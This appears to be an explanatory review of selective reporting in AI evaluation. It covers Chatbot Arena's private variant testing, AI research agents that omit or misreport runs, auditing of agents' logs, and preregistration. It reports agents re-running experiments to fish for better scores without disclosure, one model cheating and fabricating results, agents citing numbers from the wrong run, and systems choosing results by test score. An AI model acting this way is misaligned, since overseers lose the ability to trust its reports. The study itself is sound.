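The operators' other, stronger objection, in their technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, is that the simulation mixed luck with real differences in quality. If a company tests 20 different variants and releases the best one, its high score is accurate and its users get a better model. Only the part of the score due to luck is a distortion, and it shrinks as new votes come in. When the operators simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the highest-scoring one gained only about 11 points.

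Despite the argument, the evidence on the effect of luck is fairly consistent. A margin of error of 20 points means a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical variants would typically score about 20 points above their mean. Three times as many votes would reduce that lead to about 12 points, close to the operators' figure. A gain of 50 or 100 points is therefore plausible only if the variants really differ.

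New votes correct for luck only if the public model is the one the company tested. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was customised to please human voters. LMArena then added the version that Meta had released to the public. New votes also cannot correct for a model that suits the site's voters better than it suits other users. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on a set of Arena questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objected that an AI judge, not human voters, had decided those wins.

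Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the paper's 13 authors were at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and LMArena, which runs the ranking, was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues concluded that only some companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replied that any company could do so under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

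### What the ranking changed

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. The operators adopted neither proposal but changed several rules.

In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena (since renamed Arena) promised a public list of retired models from June 2025. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that the site had all but stopped showing to voters, while its official list had 47. LMArena also promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025, so that outsiders could recompute the scores. In September 2025, the site began to mark a score as "preliminary" if the model's developer had tested it anonymously before release (Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). The mark stays until enough new votes have come in. *Live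 and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, added a rule that companies that want a score on the ranking before a model's full public release must confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release.

These changes make a published score more trustworthy, but readers still can't tell how many variants a company tested to get it. The latest version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a company test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. However, nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun.

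Whether the hidden variants matter depends on the claim. For someone choosing a chatbot, new votes on the released model are enough to show how good that model is. But judging whether a training method works also requires the other variants' results, which are part of the evidence about the method. Many safety claims are about methods. In the invented example, the claim is that a kind of training reduces deception.

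### From these cases to AI safety

AI companies do not publish complete lists of their safety experiments, so outsiders cannot calculate s or m for them. The 32% figure for antidepressants cannot be used instead, because even within that class of drugs the overstatement ranged from almost nothing to 75% for vilazodone.

Omission may be more common in AI safety research, because a run usually costs far less than a clinical trial and a project may contain dozens of runs. The drug companies also knew that a regulator had their results, yet 22 unfavourable trials never reached a journal. But those companies' sales depended on how well the drugs seemed to work, and a researcher studying deception in a language model may have much less at stake.

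The direction of the distortion could also differ. In the TESS experiments, a result was "strong" if it supported the researchers' hypothesis, whatever that was. A company hoping to show that its training method works has reason to omit the runs in which the model kept deceiving people, while a team hoping to show that a model is dangerous has reason to omit the runs in which it behaved well, which would make the model look worse than it is.

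### Runs that deserve to be dropped

Some runs, such as those that crashed or loaded the wrong data, should not count towards a result. The equivalent in medicine is a "failed" trial, in which an established drug, included for comparison, does no better than the placebo. Such a trial probably could not have detected a good new drug either. Turner and colleagues classed failed trials as questionable rather than negative. They accepted that flaws might explain why some trials were unpublished, but argued that the companies owed the patients who had taken part "a cogent public reason".

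One reason to make such decisions public is that it can be hard to tell a fault from a result. Suppose a team tests a new training method, and in one run out of ten, training becomes unstable and the model produces nonsense. The team may blame the hardware and discard the run. But if the method caused the instability, anyone who plans to use it needs to know.

Omissions can also bias a record when each one is justified, because people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Suppose a useless method appears, by chance, to reduce deception in 30 of 60 runs and to increase it in the other 30. A wrong setting has affected 6 runs in each group. The team investigates only the disappointing runs, finds the 6 faulty ones and correctly drops them. It then reports success in 30 of 54 runs, or 56%. If it had examined all 60 runs in the same way, it would have dropped 12 and reported success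 in 24 of 48, or 50%.

A checker who sees only the 54 remaining runs has no reason to suspect this. If the team lists the 6 excluded runs and its reason for dropping them, the checker can look for the same wrong setting in the runs the team kept. The checker can also repeat an excluded run with the correct setting and see whether the result is still disappointing.

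## Do AI research agents leave out unfavourable runs?

AI research agents sometimes leave out unfavourable runs, but nobody knows how often. Agents are easier to study than human researchers in one respect, because the software that runs them can save every command they give, every result they see and often the reasoning they write down. Whoever operates an agent can therefore compare its paper with what it did. An outsider who has only the paper is no better off than the checker in the invented example.

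### Systems that choose by test score

Developers design some systems to select results. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source programs, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. Each program makes several attempts at the experiment, judges them and carries the best one forward. Luo and colleagues investigated the criteria used to choose the best attempt.

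Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and are supposed to use the test set only at the end, on the version they have already chosen. If an AI research agent follows that rule, its paper can leave out four of five attempts and the chosen attempt's test score will still be a fair estimate of how good that attempt is. If the agent instead picks the attempt with the highest test score, that score is partly luck. With five equally good attempts, it will be about 1.16σ too high on average, the same as for the best of five seeds.

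The experiment used an invented task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the language models could not have encountered it before. From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the attempt with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. Each program chose among the five attempts ten times per project with each set of scores, giving 200 choices with the original scores and 200 with the reversed ones.

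| Attempt's rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

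Both programs moved away from the top attempt, whereas a program that ignored test scores would have chosen the same way both times. The AI Scientist v2 picked the attempt with the worst training and validation scores about half the time.

This shows that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates results in real papers, because validation and test scores seldom disagree so completely. Some of the shift could even be justified, since a model that does very well in training and badly in testing may have memorised its examples. Both programs also date from 2025 and used language models that are now old.

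Luo and colleagues found that selection can also happen before any experiment. They offered The AI Scientist v2 twenty datasets at five levels of difficulty and asked it to pick four. When it was given only the datasets' names, 18% of its choices came from the easiest level. When it was also given the best previous score on each dataset, 47% did. A complete list of runs would not expose this, because the program never ran experiments on the harder datasets it passed over.

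The evidence on choice of measure, however, suggests carelessness more than a search for favourable results. Luo and colleagues offered the agents two equally valid accuracy measures and arranged the data so that one gave a better result than the other. With one ordering of the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed measure in all 20 runs, including the 10 in which that measure gave the worse result. With the other ordering, it usually reported both.

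### Two agents that fished for a better score

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, provides the clearest case of agents selecting runs on their own initiative. Owen and Bye asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage in which developers refine a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and its goal was to beat a strong existing method. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

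Both agents struggled to make progress and began repeating almost identical training runs, so that random variation would sometimes produce a better score. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and only for some of the measures. Sol's write-up did not mention its repeats.

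*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agents submitted their best result on each dataset. Choosing separately for each dataset inflates an average much more than choosing one best run. Suppose an agent runs a useless method ten times and tests each run on five datasets, and each score has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. If the agent reports the run with the best average, that average will be about 0.69σ too high. If it reports the best of the ten scores on every dataset, the average will be 1.54σ too high, and there may be no single model that achieved all five scores.

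Little improvement remained once Owen and Bye discounted the repeats. Fable 5's technique gave none. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training. It achieved 15% when they compared the techniques at similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that was within the rules. Part of the fall from 35% to 15% comes from the slower training, so the fall does not measure the effect of selection alone.

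Re-runs with new seeds might have shown that Sol's best run was partly luck, but Owen and Bye had better evidence because they could read what the agents had done.

Sol had a record of similar behaviour. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its safety documentation that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR, an independent evaluator, detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested. METR also estimated the length of task that Sol could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts were counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes.

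Reviewers have suspected selection in other agents' work but could not measure it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis et al., 2026) describes two case studies. In each, an agent took on the central question of an unpublished conference paper, and the people who wrote that paper graded the result. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents had six days each and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers. One reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", meaning choices the agent made after seeing the data.

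Africa's comment is an expert's impression of a finished paper, and it could apply to forking paths as easily as to omitted runs. R&D World also gives more concrete evidence. It reports that the agents reviewed their own drafts with software tools that gave conflicting reviews. The agents gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited it in their final reports.

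### Numbers from the wrong run

Larger studies of agents' papers have found many untrustworthy results, but most are untrustworthy for reasons other than omission. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The original papers' authors had proposed the research directions and helped set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. An AI judge compared each of the 135 submissions with its code and logs.

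Only 21 submissions passed the integrity check. Submissions usually failed because they claimed work the agent had never done, the paper didn't match the code, or the numbers contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4, so six of the nine agents never passed. The agents had the rules in advance, including one that every number must trace to a log entry.

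The figure of 21 depends heavily on the judging. A submission had to pass every item on the list, so one failure counted as much as ten. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the agent with the best record. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with a different company's model, twice as many passed, although the ranking of the companies stayed the same.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had people trace 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions through the agent's files. Among the claims without proper support, about four in five gave a number that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Only a minority had no source at all. Across the full set of submissions, the judge's checks almost never found blatant cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code.

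When an agent's paper contains a wrong number, the agent has usually taken it from real work. If the paper reports run B's score as run A's, run A's real score may not appear in the paper at all. An agent that did this whenever run A scored poorly would be selecting its results, while one that confused two similar file names would be making a mistake that could raise or lower the reported score. The category includes both, and separating them would require checking whether the substituted scores were usually better than the ones they replaced.

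A spot-check can catch this kind of error because the paper lists run A, so a checker can repeat the run or open its log and find a different number. A spot-check can also catch work the agent claimed but never did. The repeated runs in Owen and Bye's study are harder to find because Sol's write-up had no entry for a reader to check.

### When another analysis costs almost nothing

An AI agent can analyse a dataset fifty times overnight and keep the best version, which a researcher who needs a month for each analysis has little chance to do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) measured how much this freedom to choose among analyses could matter. They gave each AI analyst one of three datasets, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. Each analyst had at most an hour and made all the other choices itself, such as which cases to drop and what to adjust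 for.

One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The AI analysts also disagreed. Their estimates on a question about television news and political views ranged from negative to positive, even among analyses that an AI auditor had accepted as valid.

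Bertran and colleagues also varied what they told the analysts. Some analysts got neutral instructions, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and some were told to look for support for it. The strongest version openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. Depending on the dataset, the share of analysts who declared the hypothesis supported was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with that version than among analysts who were told the hypothesis was implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible had only a modest effect.

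The auditor read the full transcripts and rejected 57% of the analyses from the strongest version, compared with 21% from the sceptical one. Rejecting these analyses narrowed the gap between the two versions but did not close it. Some of the analyses that an agent had deliberately steered towards a conclusion were acceptable when judged individually.

These results, from about 5,000 runs of 2025 models, show what agents do when asked to search for support, but they don't show that agents do so unprompted. However, the person in charge can report selectively even if the agents are honest. If only one honest analysis in ten would support a claim, someone who orders 22 analyses has a 90% chance of getting at least one that does (1 − 0.9²²). Agents working in parallel finish all 22 in an hour. The chosen analysis can then come with a complete and accurate log, while the other 21 are in separate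 logs that the checker may not know to ask for.

Some companies already work this way. In R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, the head of Autoscience, which sells automated machine-learning research, describes running 100 systems towards the same goal and "taking the best of the results that come out". As with the private variants on Chatbot Arena, this suits a customer who wants a better product, but the winner's original score would be poor evidence that its method works.

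In earlier demonstrations of systems such as The AI Scientist, people also chose which outputs to show, as Fujimura (2026) notes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*. Fujimura instead reports every run of his own system. He changed the instructions during 13 development runs, then ran the final version five times, and it produced a complete paper each time.

### Agents that report their failures

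Other evidence from late 2026 suggests that agents can be open about disappointing results. Times Higher Education describes a study of 936 agents that worked for 12 weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research. Humans at the participating laboratories set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, ran the experiments and published 936 papers. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. In some of these communities, agents commonly retracted mistaken claims before publication and acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones. One agent posted a correction to its headline result and explained that the correction should not wait until the end.

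This is good evidence that agents don't always hide failures, but weaker evidence about omitted runs, because it describes how agents behaved in conversation. Measuring how often agents omit runs requires comparing each agent's runs with its paper. "As often" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many experiments failed. An agent with 30 failures and 10 successes could report 10 of each, acknowledging both equally often while leaving out 20 failures.

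The same study found that agents frequently overstated null findings when other agents reviewed only the text of their papers. A null result is disappointing in most sciences, but in AI safety it can be what the producer hopes for, such as a test that finds no sign of deception. An agent that overstates null findings could therefore make a model look safer than it is. Soha's Vietnamese news report *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) adds that when reviewers checked important criticisms by running the code and examining the data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases.

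The alphaXiv agents may have been more candid than Epoch's because their goals differed. Owen and Bye set a score to beat, and a failed run brought the agent no closer to it. The alphaXiv agents picked their own questions, worked in front of others and published their code and data. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) goes further with a large community of agents in which credit goes to proposals. A laboratory that proposes a good test wins funding whether or not the test supports the claim, so it loses no credit for a negative result. The community has published negative results and a failed prediction. But it has completed only a few rounds, and a negative result might still damage a laboratory's reputation, depending on what counts as success in the community's records.

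If agents respond to incentives much as the researchers in Franco and colleagues' study did, changing what agents get credit for could lead them to leave out fewer unfavourable runs. A checker would still need a way to confirm that fewer runs were being left out.

### Design, habit or intent?

An agent's paper can omit runs because the system's developers built it to keep only the best result, because the language model tends to omit runs whatever system it is in, or because the model is trying to mislead the reader. The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can fix a design fault by hiding the test scores until the system has chosen which result to keep. Clearer instructions or different training might correct the model's tendency. If the model is trying to mislead the reader, the checker can't rely on any record that the agent can edit.

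Luo and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the programs' design. They changed only the test scores, so the scores must have caused the change in the programs' choices, and the programs had access to the scores because their developers allowed it. However, each program ran with only one set of language models. A different model in the same program might have given the scores less weight, so part of the effect could come from the model rather than the design.

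To show that selective reporting is a model's habit, we need to see the same model do it in several settings without being told to. Owen and Bye's two agents came from different companies and behaved in much the same way, so a quirk of one company's training is an unlikely explanation. But both agents had the same task, which rewarded a high score and left plenty of computing time for retries, and many other models or people might have done the same. METR's results suggest that Sol's willingness to cheat extended beyond this one task. Bertran and colleagues gave every model every version of the instructions, so they could separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model. Their AI analysts searched through analyses and overstated their findings far more when told to look for support, so in those older models the instructions mattered more than any standing habit.

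Intent is the hardest thing to establish. Both of Owen and Bye's agents recognised that repeating runs would inflate their scores, but did it anyway. If a human researcher did this and didn't mention it in the paper, it would look like misconduct. Owen and Bye leave it open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, genuinely confused or behaving incoherently. Fable 5 partly disclosed the repeats, which makes a plan to conceal them less likely. Sol didn't disclose them, but it may have either planned to hide them or simply left out most of what didn't seem interesting.

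A more informative experiment would vary only whether the agent expects anyone to read its logs. An agent that omits runs out of habit should omit about as many either way, while one that hopes to avoid detection should omit fewer when it expects an audit. The result could still be misleading if the agent suspected it was being tested.

### What an auditor gains from the logs

An auditor who sees only the paper is unlikely to notice such faults. Luo and colleagues tested this using a 2025 Google model as the auditor. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without, and added the fault by hand where the agents had rarely committed it. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the agent's logs and code as well.

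| Fault | Caught, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing results by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| Choosing unsuitable datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Letting test data into training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Choosing a flattering measure | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |

With only the paper, the auditor correctly judged whether a project had chosen its results by test score 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 70%. The gain came from catching more of the faulty projects, as the false alarm rate hardly changed.

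Those false alarms would be a serious burden in practice, where far fewer than half of all projects may have the fault. If 100 projects in 1,000 had it, the auditor with logs would flag 67 of them and 243 sound ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong. The flags would still help a person decide which projects to read first. Newer models should do better than this auditor, though newer agents may make subtler errors.

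How an agent organises its records also affects how easily auditors can find errors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system of the same name. It also reports a test in which AI auditors looked for errors that the researchers had planted in the claims of that system and two others. The auditors did worse on the other two systems than on DiscoveryAgent. In one case, a report had dropped a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, although the evidence was in the log, scattered across separate experiments.

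Simple automatic checks can also miss numbers taken from the wrong run. One such check searches the agent's files for each number in its paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that this would accept 87% to 95% of the numbers that belonged to the wrong run, because those numbers are in the files. They built a stricter program that also compares the text around a number with the description of the run. People agreed with it on 78 of the 85 claims it approved. But it approved only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest turned out to be traceable, so a missing approval is a reason to look further rather than a sign of misconduct.

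All these methods compare a paper with the agent's records, so they cannot find unlogged runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their auditor might miss misuse that never appears in the logs.

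## Does preregistration show which experiments are missing?

Preregistration can show which planned experiments are missing from a report. Before anyone knows the results, the producer files a dated, unalterable statement of what it will run and how it will analyse the results. The checker can then compare the report with a list that the producer wrote without knowing which runs would turn out badly.

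Suppose the team in the invented example had registered a plan to try three lengths of training, four mixes of training examples and five seeds for each combination, which makes 60 runs, but reported only 40. A checker who compares the plan with the report finds that the 20 missing runs are all the ones with the longest training. The comparison takes no computing power, and the team could not have prevented it by deleting entries from its own log.

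The plan doesn't show what happened to those 20 runs. The team may have done them and disliked the results, or run out of money first. But the checker now knows to ask about them. Similarly, Turner and colleagues could count unpublished antidepressant trials only because companies had to register them with the FDA.

### How much a plan commits the producer to

Some registrations do little more than announce a study. The American Economic Association's registry of randomised experiments, which has more than 10,000 entries, requires basic information such as dates and main outcomes, but authors decide how precisely to describe the outcomes, as the World Bank economist McKenzie (2025) explains in *Pre-registration and trial design*. If the team in the invented example had registered only that it would "test whether the new training reduces deception", a checker could have noticed if the whole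 project went unreported, but not if 20 runs were left out.

A pre-analysis plan sets out in advance exactly how the researchers will analyse their data. In the invented example, it would list the 60 runs and specify whether an evasive answer counts as deception and which questions the team may drop. The team could not then choose among the six analyses described earlier without visibly departing from its plan.

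With a Registered Report, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers before the study begins. If they approve it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. That promise removes the main reason researchers gave Franco and colleagues for abandoning null results.

### Committing to a confidential plan

A company may not want competitors to read its plans, and test questions published in advance could leak into a model's training data. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the plan. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters (64 for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. There is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash.

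The company writes its plan, adds a long random number, computes the hash and posts it on a public site that records the date. After the experiment, it releases the plan and the random number. The checker computes the hash again, and a match shows that this exact plan existed on that date. Without the random number, a competitor could guess likely versions of the plan, hash each one and look for a match.

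For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), the researchers froze and hashed a set of 900 test questions on 22 May 2026, before they put any to a model, and registered their plan five days later. They keep the full set private so that future models do not train on it. A reviewer who asks for the questions can use the hash to confirm that they are the original 900.

The date on a preregistered plan is only as trustworthy as whoever records it, because someone who controls a repository can backdate its entries. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies and discloses that the dates of the first three plans exist only in the researchers' private repository. The Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, recorded the date for the fourth study.

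A hash also doesn't oblige the company to reveal the plan. The company could post 20 hashes, wait for the results and reveal only the plan that succeeded. An embargoed registration is safer, because the registry already holds the plan and will publish it on a set date. The fourth plan in *What Does a Harness Repair?* was to stay embargoed until July 2027, but the researchers ended the embargo early. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) used both a hash of the plan and an embargoed copy at OSF.

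### Do registered studies report more failures?

Registered studies report many more disappointing results than unregistered ones, but it is hard to tell how much of the difference registration causes.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that had funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public register of trials, opened in 2000. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

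Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome, which suggests that registration contributed to the fall. Without a registered main outcome, the researchers could have presented these trials as successes, and the success rate would have been much closer to the earlier 57%. But routine treatment also improved over those decades, which left new drugs less room to do better. Comparing trials from before and after a date cannot separate that effect from the effect of registration.

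Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared two kinds of psychology paper from the same era. In a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier studies, which researchers often do because they doubt the original result. Most of the gap remains without these, since only half of the 30 Registered Reports on new questions found support. Some of it may still arise because researchers choose the format themselves, and its promise of publication is most attractive to those who expect a null result.

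The third comparison comes from *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024), which collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. If researchers try analyses until one is significant, too many results will fall just on the significant side of the threshold. This excess did not differ meaningfully between registered and unregistered studies, but it was significantly smaller in studies that also had a complete pre-analysis plan.

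None of these comparisons supports a firm causal conclusion, because nobody assigned registration at random. The economists randomised the people in their experiments, but they chose whether to write a full plan, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. A study that randomly assigned some research teams to register and others not to would support a causal conclusion. Even the Center for Open Science, which runs OSF and has a strong interest in promoting preregistration, describes the impact as still "difficult to assess" in *The Registered Revisions Project*.

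That uncertainty matters most to people who hope preregistration will change how researchers behave. A checker can use a detailed plan to find a missing run whether or not the plan made the team more honest, but the checker has to read the plan to do so.

### When nobody compares the plan with the report

Even in leading medical journals, published reports often depart from registered plans without disclosing it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five of these journals had published over about six weeks, and compared each trial's planned outcomes with those in its published report. On average, a report correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 outcomes without declaring them as new.

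The researchers wrote to the journals about 58 of the 67 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The study shows that authors can switch outcomes even when editors and reviewers have access to the plan. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the reports would have been worse without registration.

Authors can make the comparison easier by listing deviations themselves. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* goes through each commitment in its plan and treats anything promised but not delivered as a deviation, to be listed in an appendix. A checker still has to confirm that the list is complete, but that takes far less time than compiling it from scratch.

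### Why medical journals made registration compulsory

For years, companies had little reason to register a trial that might fail. A 1997 US law required a public register of trials, but it covered only serious and life-threatening diseases and had no means of enforcement. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline for not disclosing trial results that suggested an antidepressant might be harmful. Later that year, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members would not consider a trial for publication unless the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began in July 2005 or later.

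Journals can refuse to publish a trial that wasn't registered when it began. The company doesn't yet know whether the trial will succeed, so it has to register every trial it might later want to publish. The register therefore includes failures, even though journals can't force anyone to publish them. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of registered trials rose by 73% over that period, from 13,153 to 22,714.

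An AI company that publishes safety results on its own website does not need a journal's approval. Someone else would have to require preregistration, such as a regulator that disregards unregistered evidence or an outside evaluator that refuses to endorse it. The requirement also works only if the company can't find out the result before registering.

### Running first and registering afterwards

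In medicine, registering a trial after it starts is risky because hospitals and patients know when it began. A small AI experiment may take minutes and leave traces only on the producer's machines, so the producer can do the runs on Monday, see which ones succeed, and register a plan for only those on Tuesday.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports three preregistered studies of models that predict the movement of fluids. For two of the studies, a program sealed the test data and would not open them unless the plan was on file and unmodified. This keeps careful researchers from opening the data too early. It is weaker protection against dishonest researchers, who could remove the lock because they wrote the program and had the data. A checker could rely on the lock more if somebody else held the data.

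*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers register their prompts, their analysis and a rule for choosing the model, then wait until a company releases a new model that fits the rule. They can't have tested that model before registering because it didn't exist yet. The proposal also relies on the observation that a result obtained by trying many analyses on one model often fails to appear on another. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether any new release qualifies, or the researchers could wait for one that suits them.

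This works well for academics who study models they did not build, but less well for the company training the next model, because its staff can test early versions months before release.

A producer can also register many plans and cite only one. If it files plans to test 20 useless methods, at least one method will probably succeed by luck, and its plan will be genuine and dated. To catch this, the checker needs to see every plan the producer has filed, including those still under embargo.

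Preregistration also cannot reveal runs that nobody registered. If the team in the invented example had planned and reported 40 runs but made 60, its plan and report would still match.

### A template for experiments on AI agents

Researchers who experiment on AI models have unusually many choices to make. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, discusses studies that use AI models as participants, for example in economic games or moral dilemmas. Researchers choose the model, the exact prompt wording, the temperature, what to do when a model refuses to answer, and how to turn its text into data. Trying again with different choices takes seconds and costs pennies, and the published paper need not mention it.

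To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The experiment had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Each version gave an anchoring index, which is positive if the model's estimates moved towards the anchor, negative if they moved away and zero if there was no effect. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from strongly negative to above 1.

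A researcher could therefore pick versions that show human-like anchoring, none at all or the reverse. But the range does not show how wrong a typical paper would be. Each version used only one model and one question, so some of the variation reflects real differences between models and questions. Results averaged over all five questions would vary less. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models show anchoring.

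Vaccaro proposes a registration template that records these choices in advance. Researchers give the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the limit on retries and the rule for handling refusals. If another language model will grade the answers, they also register that model and its instructions. They state which analyses test a hypothesis and which are exploratory, and confirm that they have not started collecting data.

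Researchers who plan to show that a result holds across several models must name all the models beforehand and report every one. Suppose an effect doesn't exist, but each model has a 50% chance of appearing to show it. Three models named in advance will all appear to show it 12.5% of the time. If a researcher tests six models, at least three will appear to show it 66% of the time. The researcher could then report only three of those, and the two papers could look identical.

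The template also includes a question about pilot runs, covering how many prompts the researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Trying fifteen prompts before settling on one is often good practice, but readers need to know about it because the researchers may have chosen that prompt for giving the result they expected. The answers can reveal some of the runs that an ordinary preregistration misses. But researchers report these runs themselves, and Vaccaro accepts that dishonest researchers can lie. She argues that a false statement on a dated record is riskier for them than saying nothing.

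Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is useful when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need preregistration more, because they make it easier to search for a favourable result. Vaccaro is right about the temptation to search, but researchers can also get around preregistration more easily when an experiment is cheap and quick, by running it before they register it. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem either, as Vaccaro points out, because the code covers only the final experiment.

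### Public declarations in AI training

Marin, an open project to build language models, goes further than most laboratories in declaring its experiments. It began at Stanford University in 2024, and a nonprofit called Open Athena now does most of the development, according to *Project Greenhouse* (2026). Marin records all its experiments as issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each issue is a numbered, dated discussion page that anyone can read, so a checker can compare its date with the training log's to see whether the declaration came first.

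Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes plenty of disappointing results. Three experiments added reformatted text from Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange to the end of training, and all three reported no major improvement over the control. Another entry calls a method for setting training parameters "not worth it". But staff curate the page by hand and include only experiments with at least one run or report, so a checker looking for abandoned experiments should start from the full set of issues.

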